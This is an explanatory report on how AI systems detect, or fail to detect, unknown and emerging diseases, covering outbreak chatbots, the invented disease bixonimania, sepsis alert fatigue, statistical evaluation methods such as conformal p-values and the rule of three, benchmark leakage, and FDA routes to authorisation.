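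Some hospitals, including Duke Health, decided against using such models. Duke's chief officer for data quality questioned whether a model that suited last month's conditions would suit next month's. Of the 26 hospitals that answered a survey for Reuter's investigation, 12 had used machine learning or another automated system in their pandemic response.

### Symptom checkers

Symptom checkers, which ask people about their symptoms and advise them where to seek care, were not very reliable even for known conditions. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* tested 22 of them in early 2020 on 45 written cases from a 2015 study, none of which involved COVID-19. The median app gave the right advice 55.8% of the time, slightly less than in 2015, and the apps missed more than 40% of emergencies.

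Developers soon built symptom checkers specifically for COVID-19. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Web-Based COVID-19 Symptom Checkers* (Munsch, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared ten of them on 50 published COVID-19 cases and 410 other cases. Several of the researchers worked for Symptoma, which makes symptom checkers, so they had an interest in the result. Because the study was done after doctors had described the disease, it cannot show what advice an infected person would have received from a general checker in January 2020, when the right advice depended on knowing that a new virus existed.

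### Asking a chatbot about a recent outbreak

A language model without web search has no information about events after its training data ends. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, doctors asked about COVID-19 treatment mentioned Paxlovid, an antiviral drug available since December 2021, but an early version of ChatGPT asked the same question did not. The researchers suggest that this was because ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021.

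New training data may not be enough to stop a model from giving old advice. In the same study, one generated reply recommended ciprofloxacin for traveller's diarrhoea, although newer guidance offered azithromycin as an alternative. In some training messages, doctors had departed from the guideline or patients had asked for a particular drug. A model trained on such messages may repeat the old advice until enough examples reflect the new guidance.

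Search lets a model read current pages before it answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, 52 questions about mpox in May 2026 with search switched on. Five infectious-disease doctors and nurses rated the replies, and a reply counted as unsafe if at least three of them judged it so. Each chatbot gave between four and seven unsafe replies, so 86.5% to 92.3% of its replies were safe.

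That is a high rate for public health advice, though the researchers chose many of the questions for their sensitivity and asked each only once. Mpox was also well known before these models were trained, so the study tests whether chatbots give sound advice on an outbreak when guidance keeps changing, not whether they can cope with an unknown disease. The study did not test the chatbots with search switched off, so it does not show how much search helped.

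A chatbot should be able to say when it cannot identify a disease. Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, using patients from four Nigerian hospitals where the possible causes included Lassa fever, dengue and malaria. Four open models had to decide from the first examination whether an illness was viral. The researchers told the models to answer "unknown" if the information was insufficient, but they rarely did, and without extra help they did no better than guessing.

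Conventional models trained on patients from the same hospitals reached accuracies of 79% and 81%. Those figures are only modestly better than the 74% or so that would come from always answering "not viral", since only about 26% of the patients in the study data had a viral illness. The models' AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85 are better evidence that they had learned something useful. The language models were fairly small or old, and stronger ones might do better. When the researchers gave the language models the conventional model's prediction, their answers were still less accurate than that prediction.

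### Learning a disease that does not exist

Models that read new text can also learn about fake diseases. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) about it. They gave the lead author a name meaning "lying loser", thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in one paper, and stated in the text that the whole study was made up.

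In April 2024, chatbots described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini explained its cause, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these replies came from questions that already named the condition, which makes the error easier to make. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other possibilities, she told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

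Researchers made the same mistake when they cited one of the preprints in a peer-reviewed journal as evidence of an emerging condition, which gave later models a more respectable source to learn from. The preprint server has since removed both papers. The chatbots of 2024 are long out of date. Current ones may well identify the name as a hoax, but only because the experiment became famous, which would not protect them against another invented disease.

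The experiment shows a conflict, for systems meant to recognise new diseases, between using new reports quickly and waiting for confirmation. Rare-disease tools such as DeepRare are useful partly because they can use a description as soon as it appears, and the first description of a real disease may be a single paper about a few patients. A system could ignore any disease that lacks several independent reports or an entry in a catalogue such as Orphanet, but it would be slower to suggest newly described diseases, as VEXAS once was. Such a filter would also have rejected the leaked notice and news reports about the pneumonia in Wuhan.

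A sensible compromise is to let a system mention a poorly documented disease as long as it states how little evidence there is. For bixonimania, the system would have told the user that the only sources were two unreviewed papers by an unknown author, and a doctor could then have dismissed the disease in a minute or two.

### Too many alarms, or too much trust

An alert helps a patient only if someone acts on it, and false alerts can create a lot of work even without a new disease. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, among 31,951 hospital stays, a model correctly flagged about 650 of the 1,049 patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged about 3,800 others, so about one in seven alerts was right. If a new infection added 2,000 false alerts, that share would fall to about one in ten.

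Staff who keep checking alerts and finding nothing wrong may start to respond more slowly or ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The Michigan nurses' complaints fit this pattern, but Wong and colleagues counted alerts and did not record how staff responded. The researchers also point out that even accurate alerts can be a burden when a hospital is short-staffed. When a new disease appears, the number of alerts can rise just as staff have the least time to check them.

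Over-reliance is the opposite problem, in which clinicians look less carefully because the software has found nothing. Finlayson and colleagues cite a mammography system that made radiologists less likely to detect disease when they relied on it too much. Those radiologists knew breast cancer well, and they would probably find false reassurance even harder to resist with a disease they had never seen.

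Missing data can make this worse. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how a sepsis model might score a patient as low risk because nobody has ordered the relevant tests. If the software fills in a normal value for each missing result, a patient with an unfamiliar illness and few tests gets a low score. That score reassures the doctor, who delays testing, so the score stays low. The researchers present this as a theoretical risk, though it seems especially likely with a new disease, because doctors do not yet know which tests to order.

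Some developers have tried to build in a warning about unfamiliar patients. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, present COMPOSER, a sepsis model that labels such patients "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. This could prevent some false alerts and some false reassurance. Like other out-of-distribution detectors, however, it could fail to flag a COVID-19 patient whose fever and low oxygen resembled bacterial pneumonia.

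At Michigan, nurses noticed the change and reported it, and a committee had the authority to stop the alerts within weeks. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that every hospital have such a committee and an easy way for staff to report problems. This works well for a system that starts sending too many alerts, but staff are much less likely to notice one that fails to send alerts when it should.

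### Misses that nobody records

The best-documented failures were easy to see. Comparison with official counts revealed Google Flu Trends' errors, and nurses could not avoid seeing the sepsis alerts. If a model had given one of the first COVID-19 patients a falsely reassuring result, there might have been no positive test to reveal the error. Singh said that COVID-19 had probably affected "many existing models in ways we don't yet fully understand".

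Such an error can be completely invisible in medical records, as VEXAS shows. If a model had diagnosed relapsing polychondritis in a man with VEXAS in 2019, its answer would have matched his doctors' diagnosis, and a test against his medical records would have counted it as correct. A hospital's own data also leave out people whom a doctor sends home and who then die elsewhere, as Ziad Obermeyer, who studies machine learning in healthcare, pointed out to Reuter.

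Error reports have the same gap. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real cases that people had triaged wrongly and found it 91% accurate. The cases came from reports to the authorities, so somebody had already recognised each mistake. For these reasons, missed unknown diseases rarely enter the record as AI failures, and a lack of such reports is weak evidence that a system is safe.

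OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, records the false diagnosis of bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström could identify the error immediately because she had invented the disease and knew that no patient had it, whereas nobody had such certainty about the men with VEXAS.

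## How can performance be measured when there are no cases to test on?

Hospital records rarely reveal that a system missed an unknown disease, so researchers test with substitutes for the missing cases. The experiments described so far used eight main ones:

| Method | What it simulates | What it can support | How it can mislead | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out disease | A disease missing from the labels | Whether a detector flags a disease it has not learned | Researchers choose the disease, and it may be easy | Roy and colleagues' 65 unseen skin conditions |
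| Training only on data from before an outbreak | A hospital on the eve of a real outbreak | Whether the method would have flagged that disease | It is one event, and the developers know what happened | Peng and colleagues' COVID-19 test |
| Deleting relatives from a database | A pathogen with no close known relatives | How distant a match the software can find | More distant relatives stay in the database | Tan and colleagues' 70 viruses |
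| Injecting an artificial outbreak | Extra patients on top of normal admissions | How large an outbreak must be to cause an alert, and how soon it does | Researchers choose its size and symptoms | The visits added to ILI Tracker's data |
| Synthetic images or patients | Signs too rare to collect | How one controlled change affects the result | The cases follow the rules of whoever made them | The edited cases in MedEinst |
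| Expert review of alerts | Daily use by health officials | The share of alerts worth having | Reviewers never see the misses | MUSES in New York |
| Previously solved cases | A patient nobody has diagnosed | Whether the system finds an answer that exists | Solved cases may be easier, and the model may have read them | The known diagnoses in the *NEJM AI* study |
| Silent prospective running | Real use, with no effect on care | False alarms, speed and workload | A new disease is unlikely to appear during the test | CURIAL-Rapide in Oxford |

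Some of these weaknesses are easy to reduce. Researchers can inject outbreaks of many sizes and report the smallest one that the system reliably detects. Experts who review alerts can also review a random sample of the cases that triggered no alert. Without that sample, they might know that 25 of 50 alerts were useful, but not whether the system missed five outbreaks or 500.

The weakness of silent running is harder to fix, because a new disease is unlikely to appear during the run. If a new lung infection reached a hospital once every ten years on average, a three-month run would have about a 2.5% chance of including an arrival. Silent running therefore measures false alarms well but provides almost no evidence about detection, so it needs to be combined with a test on held-out diseases.

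### A guarantee about false alarms

False alarms are easier to control than misses because hospitals have plenty of ordinary cases. A conformal p-value compares a new patient's unfamiliarity score with the scores of n ordinary patients whom the developers kept out of training, called calibration cases:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration patients (n = 99). If four of them have scores at least as extreme as the new patient's, p is 5/100, or 0.05. If none do, p is 0.01, the smallest possible value. A system that flags patients with p of 0.05 or less therefore flags a new patient who ranks among the five most unusual of the 100. If the new patient is ordinary and resembles the calibration patients, all 100 ranks are equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

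*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this guarantee hardly depends on the model that produces the scores. That makes it easy to apply, but meeting it is little evidence that a model can detect a new disease. A program that gave every patient a random score would satisfy the guarantee, flagging 5% of ordinary patients and 5% of patients with a new disease.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration groups a hospital might draw. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a hospital with an unlucky group could have too many false alarms for as long as it uses that group. About one hospital in 20 would have a true false-alarm rate above 9% with 99 calibration patients, or above about 6% with 999. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of users, such as 95%, but these sometimes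 catch fewer outliers.

Small calibration groups cause a different problem when a hospital tests many patients together and wants most of its alerts to be right. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of m patients from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × α / m, and flags the first k patients. The value α is the average share of false alerts that the hospital will accept.

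*Beyond Validity* (2026) examines batches of 100 cases containing five anomalies, with α at 10%. To flag only the five anomalies, the procedure needs all their p-values to be at most 5 × 0.10 / 100, or 0.005. With 100 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so even a perfect detector could not flag the five without also flagging other cases. Three standard detectors caught a median of 0% to 0.4% of anomalies across eight datasets. With 250 calibration cases, p-values could fall below 0.005, but the detectors still caught only 1.2% to 3.3%.

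All these guarantees fail if ordinary patients stop resembling the calibration cases, as they might after a hospital buys a new scanner or during a bad flu season. The hospital then has to recalibrate, but if it does so during an unnoticed outbreak, some of the "ordinary" patients may have the new disease, which would make later cases of it look less unusual.

### What 70 successes in a row can prove

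For misses, there is a simple calculation that applies when a test has none. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and r is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and advised using it when n is above 30.

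For the UCSF software's 70 successes in the deleted-database test, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/70, or about 4%, on the miss rate. Counting the single miss at the lower virus concentration raises the limit to about 6.6%.

But the calculation assumes that the 70 viruses are a random sample of the viruses the software will face, and they are not. Tan and colleagues chose viruses that already matter to human health. A virus that resembles nothing in the databases is also harder to discover, so it is less likely to be on any such list.

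The 70 results are not fully independent either, because related viruses tend to succeed or fail together. If the viruses fell into 14 groups, and the software always found either all of a group or none of it, the test would amount to 14 successes and the upper limit would be 19%.

Future viruses may also include some unlike any in the test. If w is the share of such viruses, the upper limit becomes:

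limit on the overall miss rate = (1 − w) × 4% + w × 100%

If w is 20%, the limit is about 23%. No test on known viruses can estimate w, so the true limit is unknown.

Mathematical theory does not remove this problem. Detection is learnable under Garov and Chaudhuri's relaxed definition if every new case is at least some fixed distance from every familiar one, but a hospital cannot check whether a disease nobody has seen meets that condition.

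### How many patients have a disease missing from the data?

One useful quantity can be estimated without any examples. The decision to abstain depends on q, the chance that a patient's disease is not on the classifier's list, and no unfamiliarity score measures it. The Good–Turing estimator gives an average value for diseases that are missing from the data altogether:

estimated chance that the next disease is new = (number of diseases seen exactly once) / (number of patients)

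If a clinic has records of 2,000 patients with rashes, and 60 diagnoses appear only once, the estimated probability that the next patient has a diagnosis not in the records is 60/2,000, or 3%. This works because if one patient were removed at random, their diagnosis would be missing from the remaining records only if it was one of the 60, which has a probability of 3%.

In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turn this into a conformal test by adding one to both numbers. Their system gives a list of likely diagnoses and, when necessary, a "joker" that stands for every disease not yet seen. In one of their examples, half of all new cases belong to an unseen class, so without the joker, lists meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time can do so at most 50% of the time.

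The estimate suits rare diseases much better than emerging ones because it assumes that future patients come from the same mix as past ones. In early 2019, a hospital could have used it to estimate how many of its pneumonia patients had an infection missing from its records, but not to account for a virus that had not yet begun to spread.

### How leakage makes a test too easy

Leakage means a model has information during a test that it would not have in real use. A held-out disease can leak through the detector's settings, for example when researchers try several scores or network layers and keep the one that best detects that disease. The result shows how well the detector finds a disease its developers prepared for.

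*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed using three datasets to prevent this: one of familiar cases, one of outliers for tuning and one of different outliers for the final test. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of everyday photographs, similarly requires that no category of unfamiliar image in the test appear among those used for training or tuning. The paper reports that an earlier version of the benchmark broke this rule, which turned part of the task into ordinary classification. Roy and colleagues' dermatology study also followed the rule.

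In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of outliers used for tuning could change which detector ranked first, even when those outliers were separate from the test data. Their alternative uses only the classifier's training data. They remove a few known classes at random, train a network on the rest and tune the detector to flag the removed classes. They repeat this with other random choices and keep the settings that work best on average.

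A developer with 26 skin conditions could do the same by removing, say, three at a time. This worked consistently better than tuning on random noise or slightly altered familiar images for detectors with many settings, but made little difference for those with few.

Pretraining is harder to control because the held-out disease may have appeared in a network's pretraining images, as it may have for the vision-language models. This does not always improve the score, as *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) shows that networks can be worse at flagging inputs that were in their pretraining data. Whether the score rises or falls, a test on a disease included in pretraining does not measure how the detector would respond to an unknown one.

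Researchers often cannot tell whether a model's training data included the test material. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tested four detection methods and found two unreliable on their own. On one benchmark, a general model that could not plausibly have trained on the medical questions showed the same warning signs as models trained for medicine.

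Removing duplicates may also fail to show whether a test was sound. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found heavy contamination in public collections of brain-tumour scans, but removing it did not change the model's score. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the original test was sound. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) recommends keeping some test cases private and running submitted models on an isolated server. It also suggests using digital fingerprints to find copies of an image under another name. Private cases protect against leakage only if they never appeared in a public collection.

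A test can follow all these rules and still be too easy because the stand-in disease looks very different from the familiar ones. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested detectors on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and microscope slides in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*. The detectors did well on some kinds of unfamiliar image but failed to recognise those closest to the training data as unfamiliar. A few easy diseases can raise an average, so separate results for each held-out disease are more informative.

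Mislabelled stand-ins cause the opposite error. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked popular sets of "unfamiliar" photographs and found that more than half the images in some sets contained familiar objects. If half the images in such a set are familiar, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.75, because it could rank that half no better than chance. The same could happen with a chest X-ray that shows both a held-out disease and a familiar one.

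### Guidance for hospital records

Most of this advice comes from work on images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) wrote guidance for tables of patient data and tested it on intensive-care records from Amsterdam. The detectors were meant to flag patients unlike those used to train a model that predicts whether patients leaving intensive care will die or return within a week.

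The guidance recommends testing on groups that a hospital can assemble from its own records:

| Group | Amsterdam example |
|---|---|
| Patients outside fixed entry criteria, such as age | None reported |
| Patients outside criteria that change during a stay | Patients on a ventilator, or still days away from discharge |
| Patients with a new or under-represented disease | 130 with confirmed COVID-19 and 140 with suspected COVID-19 |

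Developers can build these groups from patients whom the model's entry criteria already exclude. If there are too few such patients, developers can withhold a group from training.

The discharge test is clever because its results should follow a predictable pattern. The model's ordinary cases are patients on their last day in intensive care, so patients should look more unusual the further they are from discharge. Five of the six detectors showed this pattern. A detector that didn't show it would be a poor choice, even if it scored well on a single disease.

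The best detector in the COVID-19 test was a normalising flow, which estimates how likely each patient's record is. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for both confirmed and suspected cases. However, the ordinary records apparently date from 2003 to 2016, so changes in care or record-keeping could have made the later patients stand out. The detector may also have been responding to ventilation, since it readily flagged patients on ventilators, which many COVID-19 patients in intensive care needed. It flagged suspected cases about as well as confirmed ones, which fits both explanations, though many of the suspected patients may have had the disease.

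Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend checking which measurements caused a high score and asking clinicians whether they make sense. This could reveal that the detector is reacting to a ventilator's effects instead of a disease. They also recommend checking whether the detector flags patients from small groups that the prediction model is supposed to handle. In Amsterdam, only 4.9% of patients died or returned, and a detector that rejected most of them would defeat the model's purpose.

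The guidance assumes that developers already have some idea of which unfamiliar groups matter. It also gives no rule for choosing between detectors that do best on different groups.

The disagreement over whether a detector should flag a new scanner also affects how newer benchmarks count errors. Zhang and colleagues add altered images of familiar categories to the ordinary cases, so flagging an altered image counts as a false alarm. All the methods they tested performed considerably worse on this test. Gutbrod and colleagues separately measure how well a detector detects such changes, which is more useful to a hospital than a single combined score.

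### A protocol for a new lung infection

Suppose a group of hospitals has a chest X-ray classifier and wants to add a detector for new lung infections. The developers could test it as follows:

1. They write down the claim before looking at any results. For example, the detector should flag at least half of the patients with a new infection and no more than about 5% of other patients.

2. They collect X-rays from before 2020 and choose 12 lung infections to hold out, six for tuning and six for the final test. Closely related infections go in the same group, and no patient appears in more than one part of the data. The developers start from a network whose pretraining images they can list, so that they can check that none shows a test disease.

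3. They calibrate the detector on 999 recent patients who have none of the held-out infections. The detector flags a new patient if no more than 49 of the 999 have scores at least as extreme, which gives a p-value of 0.05 or less.

4. They fix every setting and run the final test once. Each of the six infections gets its own result, with comparison patients from the same scanners and months. A separate test uses familiar diseases on an unfamiliar scanner.

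5. They run the same fixed detector on the hospitals' first confirmed COVID-19 patients, with patients who had other kinds of pneumonia in the same weeks as controls. This adds one real emerging disease, although the developers knew about it when they designed the detector.

6. They run the detector silently for 90 days. At 200 X-rays a day, it would process 18,000 images and flag about 900. Radiologists review the flagged images mixed with 300 random unflagged ones, without knowing which are which. The hospitals keep the images and any leftover samples, so that they can check them again if somebody later describes a new disease.

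Even if the radiologists found nothing unusual in the 300 unflagged images, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1%, so up to about 171 of the 17,100 unflagged images could still show something they would have wanted to see. The radiologists might also fail to recognise a new disease.

The limit on new infections is much weaker. With 100 patients for each of the six test infections, the developers would have 600 patients but only six diseases. If the detector met its target for all six, the upper limit on the share of similar infections for which it would fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 infections, more than most hospitals could find, and it would still apply only if the next infection resembles those in the test.

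## What evidence do regulators accept?

Regulators judge a medical device against its intended use, the maker's statement of what the device does and for which patients. If a device is meant to detect one heart disease in adults, the company can test it on adults with and without that disease and count the errors. The company couldn't do this for a device meant to detect any unknown disease, because it would have no such patients to test. It could instead use known diseases left out of the training data, but even a perfect result on a handful of them would prove little about whether the device would detect a new one.

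No authorised device in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to carry a general claim that it can detect diseases absent from its training data. Even ChestLink, which signs off normal chest X-rays, searches for a list of findings.

A developer could make the narrower, more easily tested claim that its software refers any X-ray unlike those used to validate it. A regulator could check this with X-rays that show held-out diseases or come from unfamiliar scanners. The instructions would have to warn doctors that an X-ray the software accepts may still show a new disease.

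### Routes to the American market

US device law and the regulations of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are binding. FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking, and a company can take another approach if it satisfies the law. The main routes require different things:

| Route | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate |
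| De Novo classification | No predicate exists, but the risk is low or moderate and the FDA can set conditions that make the device reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is reasonably safe and effective |
| Humanitarian device exemption | For a rare condition, the probable benefit outweighs the risk |
| Emergency use authorisation | In a declared emergency, the device may be effective and its likely benefits outweigh its risks |

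The UCSF sequencing assay has breakthrough designation, which gives a company more contact with FDA staff and faster review. The company must still meet the standard of whichever route to market it uses.

### Two decisions on uncommon heart diseases

Viz HCM analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. It had no predicate, so it took the De Novo route in 2023. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*, the company trained the software on data from 301,106 patients, about 4,500 of whom had the disease, and tested it on 3,196 ECGs from three hospitals.

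EchoGo Amyloidosis, made by Ultromics, analyses heart ultrasound scans from people aged 65 or over with heart failure. It detects signs of cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal proteins build up in the heart and stiffen it. The FDA (2024) accepted as the predicate an earlier Ultromics product that detects a common form of heart failure. The two products detect different conditions, but they use the same kind of scan and both give doctors supplementary information about the heart. A 510(k) can therefore extend to a rarer disease, though Ultromics still had to test the software on patients who had it.

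| | Viz HCM | EchoGo Amyloidosis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 291 | 415 |
| Patients without it | 2,905 | 749 |
| Sensitivity | 68.4% | 84.5% |
| Specificity | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| Assumed share of patients with the disease in use | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Positive predictive value at that share | 13.7% | 15.6% |

About six in seven alerts from Viz HCM would be false. The FDA accepted this because a false alert leads to low-risk follow-up tests, while a correct one can reveal a disease that is hard to diagnose in people without symptoms.

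The agency's reasoning about missed patients is less convincing. It names false negatives as the main risk and says high specificity addresses it, but specificity measures false alarms. In the test, Viz HCM missed 92 of the 291 patients. A better safeguard is the label's warning that a negative result does not rule out the need for follow-up.

The Viz HCM decision also created a new device category for software that identifies "a single condition". Later products in this category must meet binding requirements called special controls. Companies must test on data from at least three geographically diverse sites that they did not use for training. Viz HCM's own sites were two in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem. The test data must also include enough cases to estimate accuracy in each important group of patients.

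No developer could meet these requirements for an unknown disease, and few could for a very rare one. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 340 patients in the United States, so a test with 291 patients would need most of them.

### Software that declines to answer

EchoGo Amyloidosis is an authorised device that abstains, reporting "no classification" when its uncertainty is above a fixed threshold. It did this for 14.0% of the test patients. The sensitivity and specificity in the table exclude those patients.

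In the FDA summary, sensitivity falls to 72.8% and specificity to 76.0% when every abstention is counted as an error, although the patient counts in the same document imply a sensitivity of 74.7%. When the software is forced to answer every time, sensitivity is 86.4% and specificity is 76.4%. Abstaining therefore mostly prevented false alarms. These abstentions reflect uncertainty about one known disease, so they do not show that the software would abstain on a new one.

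The summary also includes results for atypical patients. Amyloidosis usually thickens the heart wall. Overall sensitivity was 84.5%, but it was 94.2% when the rear wall of the main pumping chamber was more than 16 mm thick and 50.0% when that wall was 8 to 10 mm thick. The 50.0% figure comes from few patients and could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 74%, but it suggests that the software can miss people who lack the usual thickening.

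Ultromics reports a similar sensitivity (85%) but a higher specificity (93%) from a study with the Mayo Clinic, and says the product has breakthrough designation. A hospital considering the software should also read the FDA document, because it includes the software's abstentions and the groups in which it performed less well.

### An exemption that rarely suits screening

United States law provides a humanitarian device exemption for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the country, because some diseases have too few patients for a normal trial. A company must show that the device's probable benefit outweighs its risk and that no comparable device is on sale, but it does not have to prove that the device is effective.

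The FDA's humanitarian device exemption has a limit of 8,000 people, which for a diagnostic device counts those who would have the test rather than those who have the disease. Software that checked every ECG in a hospital network would soon exceed that limit, even if it were looking for a disease with a dozen known patients. The exemption is better suited to a test that specialists use on a few patients at the end of a long search. The limit rules out the wide screening needed to find patients whom nobody has referred.

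### Authorisation in an emergency

In March 2021 the FDA authorised the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, an armband that uses light sensors to read the pulse for three to five minutes. A machine-learning model checks the readings for signs linked to COVID-19, such as blood that clots too easily, and the device shows a red or green light, or a blue one if the result is unclear. The authorisation allowed trained staff to use it on people over five who had no symptoms and had passed a temperature check.

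FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* calls the armband a "non-diagnostic" screening device. Sepsis, cancer and severe allergic reactions can produce similar signs, so a red light did not show that the wearer had COVID-19. The armband resembles a general alarm for illness in this way, but the company still had to test it against one named disease.

The FDA's authorisation letter (2021) describes two studies that compared the armband with PCR. In a hospital, the armband matched PCR for 68 of 69 infected people and 376 of 398 uninfected people. In a school, it matched PCR for all 7 infected and all 412 uninfected people. Because the school study included only seven infected people, its results are compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%. If the armband were as accurate as it was in the hospital and one person in 100 were infected, only about 15% of its red lights would correctly indicate infection.

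The FDA accepted this because the emergency standard requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a device may be effective, a favourable balance of benefits and risks, and no adequate approved alternative. In return, it required the company to collect more data within a year of starting distribution, including 100 consecutive red lights and 1,000 consecutive green ones, each with a PCR test on the same day. Testing people with green lights was the most valuable part because it could reveal infections the armband had missed.

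Emergency authorisation cannot help with a disease that nobody has recognised. The US health secretary made the legal determination underlying emergency authorisations for COVID-19 on 4 February 2020, five weeks after the alerts about Wuhan. The armband was authorised 13 months after that determination.

The FDA has since tried to speed up the first laboratory tests for a new pathogen. FDA's *Consideration of Enforcement Policies for In Vitro Diagnostic Tests* (2025) is final guidance on the factors the agency will consider when deciding whether manufacturers may offer certain unapproved tests in a declared emergency. In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on validating tests for emerging pathogens, and RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs used in public health emergencies* reports that this guidance is now final. Both documents concern tests on samples such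 as swabs and blood, so they would not help the developer of a chest X-ray model.

### Can a company update its model for a new disease?

A predetermined change control plan describes future changes to a device and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. Some other changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Congress passed a law in 2022 giving the FDA the power to authorise these plans, but the FDA's final guidance on what to put in them, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding.

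Suppose an authorised device detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and its plan allows retraining as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of old cases does not fall. During an outbreak, the company could add X-rays of pneumonia cases the device had missed to the training data, whatever their cause, because the device would still be detecting pneumonia. Adding "COVID-19" as a separate answer would change the intended use, so the company would normally need a new submission. A plan can therefore help a device detect a listed finding when its cause is new, but it is unlikely to allow the device to be changed to identify a new disease.

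The FDA's broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, covers marketing applications and the management of a device over its whole life, including monitoring after sale. The FDA put it on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October. For now, it remains a draft that companies can consult but do not have to follow.

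Generative AI raises the question of intended use again, because a chatbot can suggest any disease described in its training text. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the agency's discussion paper lists uncertain limits on intended use among the risks. Regulators could authorise a model for a set of named diseases and require it to refer all other cases, but the company would then have to show that the model can detect when a patient's condition is outside the set.

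### Tests that a laboratory makes for itself

Most clinical metagenomic sequencing in the United States has avoided FDA review so far because laboratories offer it as a laboratory-developed test, which a single laboratory designs and runs. Federal rules require the laboratory to check the test's accuracy and precision, but the FDA does not normally review that evidence before the laboratory uses the test on patients. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to regulate these tests as medical devices, but a federal court struck it down in March 2025.

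The UCSF assay and the Karius Test are both laboratory-developed tests. The Karius Test looks for microbial DNA in blood and uses AI to compare it with more than 1,000 pathogens. According to Medical Device Network, it has been on sale since 2017 and later received breakthrough designation. LabMedica's *Collaboration expands access to rapid metagenomic diagnostics for complex infections* describes an agreement to offer Karius's tests through Mayo Clinic Laboratories, with results within 24 hours of a sample's arrival.

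BARDA DRIVe's *From Bench to Patient*, the record of a US government meeting in January 2023, explains why approval is difficult. Elliot Cowan, a regulatory specialist, expected a metagenomic test to need the De Novo route because there was no predicate. There was also no gold standard to compare it with, since an ordinary PCR panel cannot confirm a pathogen it does not test for. Cowan called the FDA's draft guidance, published in 2016 and unchanged until at least 2022, largely irrelevant.

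Cowan also said that the FDA was open to evidence from computer simulations, such as the UCSF test with deleted viruses. In 2024, Tan and colleagues still listed the lack of regulatory guidelines for validation as an obstacle to wider use.

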